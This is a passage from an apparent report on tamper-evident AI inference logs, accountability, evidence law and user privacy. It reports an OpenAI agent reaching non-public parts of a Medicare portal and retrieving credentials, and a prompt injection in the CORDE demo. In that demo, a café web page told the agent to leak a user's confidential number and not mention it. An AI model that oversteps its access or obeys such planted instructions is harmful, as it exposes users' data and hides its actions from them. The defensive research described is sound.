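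4. Match the text. The entry contains a salted hash of the reply. The provider hands over the text and the salt, and the ombudsman recomputes the hash. If the provider has deleted the text, the customer's exported copy will do, but only if someone still has the salt. It would be safer to include the salt in her receipt.
5. Identify the versions. The provider's entry names the model and contains a hash of the system prompt, and the bank's record names the filter. The ombudsman also reads the change log for the following days. If the bank added a warning about fees the next morning, it may have noticed the mistake.
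6. Rebuild the sequence. The two companies' clocks may differ by a few seconds, which is enough to put the reply before the question. If each record includes the hash of the message it responds to, the hashes fix the order.

Suppose these checks indicate that the model wrote "no fee applies" and that the bank's filter let the sentence through. Each conclusion has its own evidence and its own gap:

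| Conclusion | Evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The provider had logged this reply by that evening | The inclusion proof and the ombudsman's tree head | That the provider logged every other reply |
| This is the text the provider logged | The hash and the salt | That the entry was true when the provider wrote it |
| The reply reached the customer | Her receipt and exported copy | That she read it before she repaid the loan |
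| The named model and filter produced it | The version fields and the change log | That the software running matched those names |
| The reply was wrong | Her mortgage contract | Why the model made the mistake |

A company that announces that its log "passed verification" has usually established only the first two.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the bank asked the assistant the same question again and showed the ombudsman a correct warning about the fee, this would prove little. Models usually choose words partly at random, and even when they don't, the other requests a server is handling can affect rounding and change the reply. Du and Chen got exact repeats from open models by fixing the weights, software and seed and replaying requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server, but a busy commercial service doesn't run under those conditions.

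Rerunning the model can at least show how often it makes a mistake. If 30 out of 200 reruns produce "no fee applies", the customer's account becomes more plausible, but the ombudsman still doesn't know what the assistant told her. If none of the 200 reruns produces that answer, the ombudsman can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5 per cent. An assistant with an error rate of 1 per cent would still mislead about 500 out of 50,000 customers who asked.

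A rerun is more informative if the record includes the full prompt with any retrieved documents, the settings, the seed, the numerical precision and the versions of the serving software and hardware. The provider also has to keep the old model. For an agent, the record should also include the response from every outside service, because a website may have changed or gone offline by the time anyone investigates.

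### When two companies blame each other

The investigation is harder if the records conflict. Suppose the provider's log contains "no fee applies", but the bank's log shows that the provider sent a warning. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) designed *PeerReview* for such disputes between computers run by different organisations. Each computer keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and signs a summary of the log with every message. The recipient returns a signed acknowledgement. Other computers act as witnesses and do more than the witnesses of a certificate log: they read the entries, run a reference copy of the software on the logged inputs, and compare the results with the logged outputs.

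PeerReview guarantees that if a faulty computer's behaviour affects an honest one, the honest computers eventually either get proof of the fault or keep the faulty computer under suspicion because it does not answer their requests. It also guarantees that nobody can produce valid proof against an honest computer, which can always clear itself of suspicion by answering. In the mortgage dispute, the provider could clear itself with the bank's signed acknowledgement of the message "no fee applies". The bank could not produce a signed message containing a warning, because the provider never signed one.

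These guarantees hold only if each computer has at least one honest witness and its software always gives the same output for the same input. The bank's filter may meet the second condition, but the model generally doesn't.

Audita, which Du and Chen published in August 2026, aims to provide similar protection for robots and language-model agents. Every agent signs its messages and includes the hashes of the messages it acted on. After an accident or a mistaken payment, the system follows these references backwards and discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the harm. In all the scenarios Du and Chen tested, each message in a set of k gets a responsibility score of 1/k. If two agents each sent an order that was enough to trigger an early repayment, removing only one order would change nothing,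 so both orders belong to the set and each scores ½. These scores measure involvement, not shares of the compensation.

Before reporting a cause, the system replays the events without it. With fixed open models, one exact replay is enough. With a commercial model, the system has to run both versions many times and compare how often the harm occurs. It reports the cause only if the rate falls by at least

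δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

where δ is the smallest reduction that counts, α is the accepted risk of a false report and n is the number of runs of each version. With 200 runs and a 5 per cent risk, the reduction has to exceed δ by about 21 percentage points. Minor causes would go unreported.

To find an agent at fault, Audita also requires that the agent's own signed messages broke a duty registered in advance. This corresponds to PeerReview's protection of honest parties. Du and Chen simulated 600 incidents in which an attacker with a valid key manoeuvred an innocent agent into causing harm. The innocent agent was a cause of the harm every time, but Audita never found it at fault. An agent also can't clear itself by deleting messages, because Audita marks them as missing, identifies their author and widens the range of possible responsibility.

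The tests only partly support the design. In a group of agents that solved maths problems, Audita's responsibility scores had an average error of 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language model asked to find the culprit. But on 184 recorded failures that nobody could replay, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 per cent for language models. A dispute over a commercial model would often resemble this second test. The results for physical accidents come from simulations. The guarantees also assume that nobody steals a key and that agents communicate only through the recorded channel.

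The finding of fault also depends heavily on the registered duties. It changed in 69.8 per cent of cases when Du and Chen changed the duties but not the facts. If the bank's assistant followed all its registered duties and made an honest mistake about the fee, it would not be at fault under Audita. The bank might still have to compensate the customer, as Air Canada had to compensate its passenger.

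### Evidence in court

A US federal court would probably admit the customer's screenshot. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires her to offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the screenshot is what she claims, and her own testimony that she took it can meet that standard. The bank can argue that she forged it, and the jury decides whom to believe. Rule 901 also lets a party authenticate a record by describing the system that produced it and showing that the system gives accurate results.

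Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify some electronic evidence in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the provider's log entry. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, such as the contents of the customer's phone. Experts usually authenticate the copy by comparing its hash with that of the original. The opposing party must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

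An authenticated record can still face other objections, such as hearsay. The customer would offer the reply to show what the assistant told her, not to show that no fee applied, so the hearsay rule would not normally exclude it. The bank would offer its log to show that the assistant gave a warning. If the court treated the log as hearsay, the bank could rely on the exception for business records, unless the customer showed that the bank's way of keeping its records made them untrustworthy.

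A hash can support a witness's statement, but how useful it is depends on when someone computed it. If the bank's engineer certifies today that a printout matches the log, a hash computed today supports the claim that the copy is exact. But the court has only the engineer's word that nobody changed the entry in the preceding eight months. The court can check that against the ombudsman's tree head from the evening of the answer, without relying on the engineer's honesty. Someone still has to explain how the software made the entry and why it should match what the customer saw.

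The European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services goes further. Courts may not reject an electronic document merely because it is electronic. If a time stamp comes from a "qualified" service, which a national authority supervises, courts must presume that its date is accurate and that the data have not changed. Amendments in 2024 created a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in a qualified electronic ledger. If the provider used such a ledger, the court would treat the entry as unaltered unless the bank proved otherwise. The presumption does not cover whether the entry was true when the provider wrote it.

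### Altered records, missing access and late disclosure

Tamper evidence would have helped the DigiNotar investigators, because hashes stored elsewhere could have shown which logs had changed. In three prominent AI cases, however, the public dispute has not centred on altered records.

In January 2026 Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider claimed that its moderation was working. As Kamimura points out, outsiders could not check whether the system had refused any requests. They could see images that users had posted, which showed that the safeguards often failed. But regulators would have needed records of the requests and filter decisions to find out how often the filter worked and when it changed, and only the provider could record those. The obstacle was access, so a tamper-evident log would not have helped outsiders unless they could inspect it.

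Access to a log of refusals would not have settled the matter either. Suppose a system produced 3 million harmful images and refused 1 million similar requests, a refusal rate of 25 per cent. If the provider then sent itself 6 million more harmful requests and refused them all, the rate would rise to 70 per cent. The log would still show an outcome for every attempt, and every hash would be correct. Investigators could compare the log with images found online, since a Grok image without an entry would point to an omission. They would need the original files, because an image's hash changes when a platform compresses it.

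The main problem in the Medicare case was late disclosure. On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicines for skin conditions when it gained access to non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not e-mail Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. The e-mail went to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later.

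OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the e-mail, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). By then OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and hashes would not have made that search faster.

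OpenAI controlled the record of what its agent did. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September neither the company nor the government had released the agent's logs. Security researchers instead examined old copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive, a public library of web pages. Martin confirmed that the code sent visitors to a guest address that required no login, and suggested that the files the agent wrote to the server might have been ordinary chart images. This weakens the claim that the agent had to break in. But OpenAI's e-mail also described a way to make the server carry out instructions, and a small test file that the agent created and read back. The logs might explain those actions, which an open guest address does not.

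OpenAI's account also changed. In the September e-mail, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. On 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays details that include credentials among the data the agent retrieved. OpenAI published the correction itself, so the first review may have missed them. If an outsider had held a tree head from June, Australian investigators could have confirmed that any logs they received were the original ones, but the disclosure would not have come any sooner.

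In *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides had the chat logs central to the case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI responded that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, and filed fuller transcripts with the court under seal. It also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times. The two sides disagreed about context and responsibility, so proof that nobody had edited the transcript would have changed little. But if Adam's parents had not been able to unlock his phone, they would have depended on OpenAI for the text.

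A record of filter decisions could matter more in this case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that no safeguard ended the conversations. Anyone can run old messages through a moderation model, but only a record made at the time can establish whether the live system flagged them and what it did next. OpenAI controls that record, so a commitment held by an outsider would let the court check that nobody had changed it after the lawsuit began.

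## Who else can read the records, and what that costs users

A stored record that lets an ombudsman check the answer about the repayment fee also lets other people read what the customer wrote. She may have said she wanted to repay early because of a divorce or an inheritance, which the assistant didn't need to know.

### What stored conversations reveal

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used a language model to look for personal information in 1,242,109 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and found it in 428,865 of them (34.5 per cent). In a sample of 200 messages that the researchers examined more closely, this information appeared in everyday requests for help with education, money, relationships and health.

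*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) looked for health information in 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found it in about 21 per cent. About 3.6 per cent fell into the two highest risk levels, the higher of which means an extreme risk that someone could identify the user. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), more than half of the conversations about mental health contained personal data. The first two sets of figures are approximate because automatic classifiers produced them. A bank's assistant would probably collect less information about health and more about income and debts.

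Companies often keep these conversations for their own purposes. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) compared the privacy policies of six US developers. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. OpenAI received 751,976 requests to delete data worldwide in 2024, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026).

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

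A court can override such a request. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases went to a single federal court in Manhattan, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). The publishers wanted to see users' chats to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, the news organisations suing OpenAI asked magistrate judge Ona Wang to order the company to keep all its records of ChatGPT's output. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not say whether it would do so without a court order. In her *Order* (Wang, 2025) of 13 May, Wang told the company to "preserve and segregate" all output data it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy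 law might require it.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the products affected:

| Covered by the order | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) | API customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not store |

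OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. A user who deleted a chat in June 2025 could expect it to be gone by the end of July, but a court order required OpenAI to keep it. The company stored these chats separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and appealed the order.

OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025, under terms that the two sides agreed and the court issued on 9 October. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites, many of them news sites. In October, OpenAI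 described the remaining material as limited user data from April to September 2025. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025 could therefore still be in storage.

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI removed identifying details from the sample but refused to hand over the whole sample. Wang ordered it to do so, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. OpenAI held tens of billions of chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026),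 so the sample was a small fraction.

It was difficult to remove personal details without also removing evidence. OpenAI delivered the sample on 15 December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per chat. Wang called the result unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* that in March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million anonymous chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these chats predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

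OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one copy per 830,000 chats. If the sample resembled the conversations in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, about 4 million of the chats contained health information.

The publishers dispute that the sample was representative. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), they alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of chats, had continued deleting after the May 2025 order, and had replaced about a tenth of the chats selected for the sample. OpenAI rejected the accusations the following month, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). As of November 2026, Stein had yet to decide whether training on the articles was fair use, according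 to Hendrix.

Parties to smaller lawsuits can also request chats. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil subpoenas through courts in California if they contain enough information to find the account, such as an e-mail address. It notifies the user where the law allows. It may also object if one party requests the other's chats without first trying to get them from that party. If the mortgage customer sued the bank, the bank could ask her for any chats she'd had about the loan with another assistant.

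### Police requests

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data became public in October 2025. According to Stanford CIS (2025), a research centre on internet law, an undercover agent was talking to the administrator of websites that hosted child abuse material. The administrator described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the replies. The agent didn't know who he was, so the government asked OpenAI for information about the user behind those prompts. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* reports that the prompts appeared to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes. Even a harmless prompt can therefore identify the user who wrote it if someone else knows its wording.

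The FBI has also used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok from xAI. Stanford CIS (2026) points out that the FBI already knew the suspect's identity and could specify the account. With a "reverse" warrant, police instead start with a piece of information and ask a company which users match it. The EFF, a digital rights group, warns that such orders can expose many innocent people, and argues that bulk orders often fail the constitutional requirement to describe what the police may search. A provider with a searchable archive of prompts could receive an order for the names of everyone who had asked about a particular poison.

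OpenAI reports how many requests it receives from governments. Non-content requests are for details such as names, e-mail addresses and payment information, while content requests are for prompts, answers or files.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content requests received | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content requests received | 13 | 75 | 146 |
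| Emergency requests received | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Content requests rose elevenfold between the first and last of these periods, though some of the increase may reflect growth in the number of users. The newest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, which does not give the number of requests that led to disclosure. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts, and one of ten emergency requests. A year earlier, it had disclosed data for ten of 13 content requests. Anthropic received only two content requests in the second half of 2025 and provided data for both. These are small numbers for services with hundreds of millions of users. They also leave out US national security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

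### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

A person can usually keep confidential exchanges with their lawyer out of court, but this protection doesn't automatically extend to exchanges with an AI. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal court in New York ruled in February 2026 that documents a defendant had created with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, even though he later gave them to his lawyers. The court reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data, and that the defendant had not used Claude on his lawyers' instructions. The government had found the documents on his own devices, so prosecutors would have had them even if Anthropic had deleted its copies.

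A federal court in Michigan reached a different result that month in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. It refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over material about her use of ChatGPT in the lawsuit, because US law protects work that a party prepares for litigation. Neither ruling would clearly protect the mortgage customer's conversation with the bank's assistant, because she was asking about her loan rather than preparing a lawsuit, and the bank has its own copy.

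### Staff and intruders

A provider's employees may read chats without a court order. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users appear to plan harm to others to a small team of reviewers, who can ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. If a filter flags an innocent conversation by mistake, a stranger may read it.

US providers must also report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 such reports and received 146 government requests for user content. Counts of government requests therefore understate how much user content reaches the authorities.

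People without permission can also read records if they are poorly secured. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Hash chains and witnesses would not have prevented this exposure, because they don't restrict who can read a log.

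### What metadata can reveal

A company can reduce these risks by storing no text, but the remaining data may still expose a user. Even if a log lists only an account number, a time and a filter decision, an entry that reads "refused, self-harm, 3.12 a.m." reveals something very private. Several refusals in a category such as "immigration fraud" could attract an investigator's attention, even if the filter misclassified a student's essay. Requests for non-content data can then connect the account to a name or payment card, and OpenAI receives far more of these than requests for content.

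Times can also identify a person in a log that replaces account numbers with random codes. Suppose the provider's 10 million daily requests come from 5 million accounts, two from each. About 7,000 requests arrive every minute, so a given account has roughly a 0.14 per cent chance of being active in a particular minute. If the customer's former husband knows one minute when she used the assistant, about 7,000 accounts match. Knowing more times narrows the list quickly:

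- Two known minutes: 5 million × 0.0014² ≈ 10 accounts
- Three known minutes: 5 million × 0.0014³ ≈ 0.01 accounts

The last figure is the expected number of other accounts that match by chance, so three known minutes would almost certainly single her out. He could then see all the other entries under her code. The calculation assumes that people use the service at random times, but many are active at the same hours, so he might need one or two more known minutes. Giving every request a new code would prevent this, but auditors could then no longer connect repeated attempts by the same user.

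### Whether people ask less when someone records them

If people expect others to read their chats, they may stop asking about an illness, a debt or an abusive partner. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The better evidence for it comes from studies of web use and government surveillance, not of AI chats.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation. The sudden fall is consistent with a chilling effect, but Penney could not observe why individual readers stayed away. Reading about terrorism under government surveillance also differs from asking a bank about a fee, so any chilling effect there may be larger or smaller.

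Research on chatbots offers less evidence about whether people withhold information when they expect a permanent record. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students explained their decisions aloud while they used a chatbot. They tended to disclose sensitive information if they thought the chatbot needed it for a good answer, and some did so because protecting it took too much effort. Others withheld details such as a Social Security number. The study was small and did not compare people who expected a permanent record with people who did not.

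*Bowling with ChatGPT* found that disclosure became more common over time, which suggests that ordinary logging does not make most users more guarded. But the users may not have thought about who could read their chats, and people who avoid chatbots for fear of exposure would not appear in such data. A fairer test would be to tell randomly chosen users that an outside body could inspect their chats for a year, then compare their questions with those of other users.

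### Costs of keeping text and costs of tamper evidence

None of the disclosures described here depended on a tamper-evident log. OpenAI's chats were available to the publishers because OpenAI had stored them, and DeepSeek's were exposed because the company had stored them badly. Tamper evidence adds different costs, which remain even if the log contains only salted hashes:

| Cost to the user | Ordinary log with full text | Tamper-evident log with salted hashes only |
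|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains the log and reads the conversation | Yes | No |
| Times and account links expose her | Yes, if the log includes them | Yes, if the log includes them |
| A trace remains after deletion | Only in copies and backups | Yes, at least a hash |
| An outsider can confirm that a leaked copy is genuine | Difficult | Yes, with the salt and an inclusion proof |

An operator can remove a row from an ordinary database without leaving a gap. In a Merkle tree, the operator can delete the text and the salt but has to keep the hash, or a hash higher up the tree, because later proofs depend on it. The hash reveals nothing about the text once every copy of the salt is gone. But if the time and account number are part of the entry, they may remain and show that the customer had a conversation she wanted to erase. A receipt on her phone could reveal the same thing to anyone who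 searched it.

Unsalted hashes are more dangerous because they can undo de-identification. Suppose a publisher's expert has a chat that needed no redactions because it contained no names. The expert could hash the text and look for the same value in the provider's log, which might list an account number next to it. Police who knew the exact wording of a prompt could find its author the same way, even if the provider had deleted every conversation.

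Tamper-evident records also harm users by making entries hard to deny. If a thief publishes only a chat, the customer can plausibly claim that someone invented it. But if the thief also publishes the customer's salt and an inclusion proof, anyone can confirm that the provider logged exactly that text. E-mail has a similar problem because many mail servers sign outgoing messages to help recipients filter out forgeries. When WikiLeaks published stolen e-mails from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, outsiders used these signatures to confirm that many were genuine.

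Such a proof would still not establish who typed the prompt, since a relative might have used the customer's phone. In her dispute with the bank, she wants the record to be hard to deny, because that stops the bank from calling her copy a forgery. But the provider has to create the proof on the day of the conversation, before she knows whether she will want to rely on the record or disown it.

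## Keeping the evidence while exposing less

Many designs for inference records store a hash in place of the prompt. This does not protect prompts that are easy to guess, because anyone who obtains the log can hash likely prompts and look for a match.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Suppose a thief copies the provider's log and wants to know what the mortgage customer asked. The thief writes 1,000 versions of "Can I repay £5,000 of my mortgage early?" and fills in every whole-pound amount up to £1 million, which makes a billion likely prompts. If the thief's computer tests ten billion hashes a second, a plausible speed for a fast graphics processor, the search takes:

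10⁹ prompts ÷ 10¹⁰ hashes per second = 0.1 seconds

The thief can check each result against all 10 million hashes from that day, so one search covers every customer. A long prompt about the customer's divorce would be safe, because nobody could guess its exact wording. Short fields are the easiest to guess. OpenWallet Foundation's *Selective Disclosure Mechanics*, a guide for developers of digital identity documents, gives the example of a hashed age between 18 and 100, which takes at most 83 guesses. A filter decision with four possible outcomes takes at most four guesses.

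Kamimura's proposed format for refusal records requires a hash of every prompt but no salt. Kamimura acknowledges the risk of guessing and suggests access controls, rate limits and short retention. None of these stops a thief who already has a copy of the log from testing guesses on their own machine. The draft's sample entry illustrates the problem, since the digits printed for its prompt hash match the hash of "Hello World!".

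### A secret salt for each record

The provider can stop such guessing by hashing a salt, a secret random value, together with the text:

commitment = H(salt, text)

A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. To test a single guess at the prompt, the thief would have to try them all, which would take about 10²¹ years at the same speed. The log contains only the commitment. The provider stores the salt with the text and can include a copy in the customer's receipt.

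*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on certifying AI models, requires a commitment to be both hiding and binding. The salt hides the text, and the hash binds the provider to it, so the provider can't later find a new salt that gives a different answer the same hash.

Every record needs its own salt. If the provider used one salt for the whole log, revealing it in a single dispute would expose every other record to guessing. Identical prompts would also produce identical hashes, so an observer could see which customers had asked the same question. Separate salts for 10 million records a day take up only 160 megabytes.

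### A separate commitment for each field

If the provider makes one commitment to the whole record, it can't prove what the filter decided without also revealing the prompt. Committing to each field separately avoids this. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell) standardised this approach for signed data such as digital identity documents. An IETF draft (2025) gives the example of a person who shows one organisation only their address and another only their date of birth.

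Suppose the customer's record has eight fields: prompt, answer, time, account number, model version, system prompt version, filter decision and filter version. The provider commits to each field with its own salt, arranges the eight commitments in a small Merkle tree and enters the tree's top value in the log. To show an auditor the filter decision, it sends:

- the word "allowed" and the salt for that field;
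- three hashes that connect the field to the top value of the small tree;
- the usual inclusion proof that connects this value to the log's signed tree head.

The auditor learns that the filter let the answer through but learns nothing about the customer's question. If all eight fields shared a salt, the auditor could use it to guess the model version, the account number and perhaps the prompt. The eight salts add 1.28 gigabytes a day, compared with 100 gigabytes for the text.

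The main weakness is that the provider chooses which fields to show. It could prove that its filter had checked the answer without disclosing that the answer was wrong. An auditor therefore needs a fixed list of fields and the power to demand any of them.

Xing and colleagues let users disclose parts of a conversation, down to a single question and its answer. The user and the provider both sign the chosen exchanges, so a recipient can check them without relying on the provider's website. The proof remains valid after the user deletes the original chat, so the user can't withdraw it.

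### Destroying the key and keeping the log

Deleting text is difficult when copies sit in archives and on backup tapes. If the provider encrypts each record with its own key, it can make all the copies unreadable by destroying the key, a practice known as crypto-shredding. Kamimura recommends support for it in connection with data that identify users. The customer's record would go through these steps:

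1. The provider generates a random 32-byte key and encrypts the prompt, the answer and their two salts.
2. It puts the encrypted bundle in its archive and the key in a separate store.
3. It enters the top value of the record's small tree in the log.
4. When the retention period ends, it destroys the key.

The two salts have to be inside the bundle. If a copy survived elsewhere, a thief could still guess a short prompt. The provider can keep the salts for other fields longer. Suppose it destroys the key after a year but keeps the time, the model version and the filter decision, together with their salts. An auditor can then still check that:

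- the record is in the log and has not changed since the provider published the tree head;
- later versions of the log still contain it;
- the model version, the time and the filter decision are those the provider logged.

The auditor can no longer find out what the customer asked or what the assistant told her. But if the customer kept the exact reply with its salt and the small tree's hashes, she can still prove what the provider logged.

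Nobody can prove that a key no longer exists. The provider may have kept a copy, or a backup of the key store may contain one. If the provider calculated all its record keys from one master key, it can calculate the destroyed key again. The encrypted text also remains, so anyone who breaks the encryption in thirty years could read it. Whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data is a separate legal question.

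### Splitting a key among several parties

A key that only the provider holds does not protect records from the provider's own staff. With a split key, no single party can open them. In a two-of-three scheme, three holders each receive a share, and any two can recover the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. The key is a number s, and a second random number a turns it into a straight line:

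share number x = s + a × x

If s is 7 and a is 3, the shares are 10, 13 and 16. Suppose the ombudsman holds the first share and a consumer body holds the second. Together they can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so the key is 10 − 3 = 7. The ombudsman alone can't work out the key, because a line through 10 could start at any number. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so the size of a share gives no hint of the key.

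Sending out shares for 10 million keys a day would be cumbersome. The provider could instead encrypt each day's record keys with one public key, and the holders could split the matching private key. To open the customer's record, two holders each apply their share to her encrypted record key and combine the results. They never assemble the private key, which would open every record from that day. The holders should generate the private key jointly, since a provider that generated it alone could keep a copy. When the retention period ends, two of the three holders must destroy their shares so that the third can't open anything.

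More holders make theft harder but add delay, and two holders can still conspire. If two lose their shares, nobody can open the records. Similarly, an agent's owner who loses the key to Figuera's encrypted receipts can't read past ones. The log's public part also reveals which service signed each receipt and which receipts belong to the same access token.

A thief with a service's signing key could forge receipts and backdate them, so Figuera checks whether the key was still valid when the log received the receipt.

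Splitting a key protects only the stored text. The provider still handles the prompt in readable form while the model answers, and could save another copy.

### CORDE: declare first, then disclose

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called CORDE. It runs the model inside a TEE, where the provider can't read the user's prompts. But an agent that searches the web has to send queries outside the TEE, and the provider may need information to investigate a fault or suspected misuse. Under CORDE's "confine or declare" rule, a user's data and anything derived from them stay in the TEE unless the system first records exactly what will be released, to whom and why, in a log the user can read.

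The agent's software sends this declaration to a log service in a second TEE, and sends the data only after receiving confirmation that the log has recorded the declaration. The functions that send data out accept only declared data, check the recipient and use each declaration at most once. A separate tool inspects the program for ways around the rule. The tool took less than eight minutes to check the agent's code and the libraries that the code calls.

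The log assigns consecutive numbers to each user's declarations. When the user asks for them, the log service signs the latest number along with a fresh random value from the user, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as new. If the latest number is 40 and declaration 17 is missing, the user's software reports an error.

Attestation alone would not prevent split views, because a provider could run two copies of the genuine log software, record disclosures in one and show the user the other. Both copies would pass attestation. In CORDE, each log service therefore generates its own key pair inside its TEE, and the public key identifies that log. Each copy of the agent service is tied to one log's key for as long as it runs. Before sending any data, the user's software checks which log the agent service is tied to, and it later accepts only declarations signed under that log's key.

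Saved conversations could be used to get around this, because another copy of the service may open them while the user is offline. The log service therefore holds the key to the conversations and releases it only to approved software tied to the same log. This serves the same purpose as outside witnesses, but users have to trust the hardware instead.

Using invented data, Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the system with a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an agent in outside text. A user gave the agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to anyone. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions to open another address that included the number and not to mention doing so. The agent followed the instructions and gave only the opening hours in its answer.

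CORDE did not stop the leak, but the user's log contained the full address, including the number. The user could report the incident without revealing the number to the provider. A second agent, also inside the TEE, read the saved conversation and traced the instruction to the web page. Its report to the provider left out the number, and CORDE declared the report before sending it. The second agent decided what to remove, so a less careful model could have disclosed the number to the provider, though the user could have seen this in the log.

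The test program acted as the user and wrote the incident summary, so the demonstration does not show that a real person would have noticed. The declared reason was no help, since it was only that the system was running a tool the model had selected. Agents in the speed test averaged 18.54 tool calls per task, so someone who gave an agent 20 tasks a day would have about 370 declarations to read.

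The speed test used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks through imitations of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks with and without CORDE's declarations:

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 seconds | 154.34 seconds (+0.44%) |
| Time spent on declarations per task | None | 0.801 seconds (0.52%) |
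| Tasks completed successfully | 13.28% | 13.28% |

All 13,402 tool requests that reached the test services matched a declaration. The delay looks small partly because the model was slow. If a faster model made the same calls in 15 seconds, declarations would add about 5 per cent. Both versions ran inside a TEE, so the figures also exclude the overhead of the TEE itself.

One log service handled about 880 declarations a second. The provider in the bank's case receives an average of 116 requests a second. If each request led to as many tool calls as an AppWorld task, the provider would need three such services. It could divide its users among them because each user needs to see only their own declarations.

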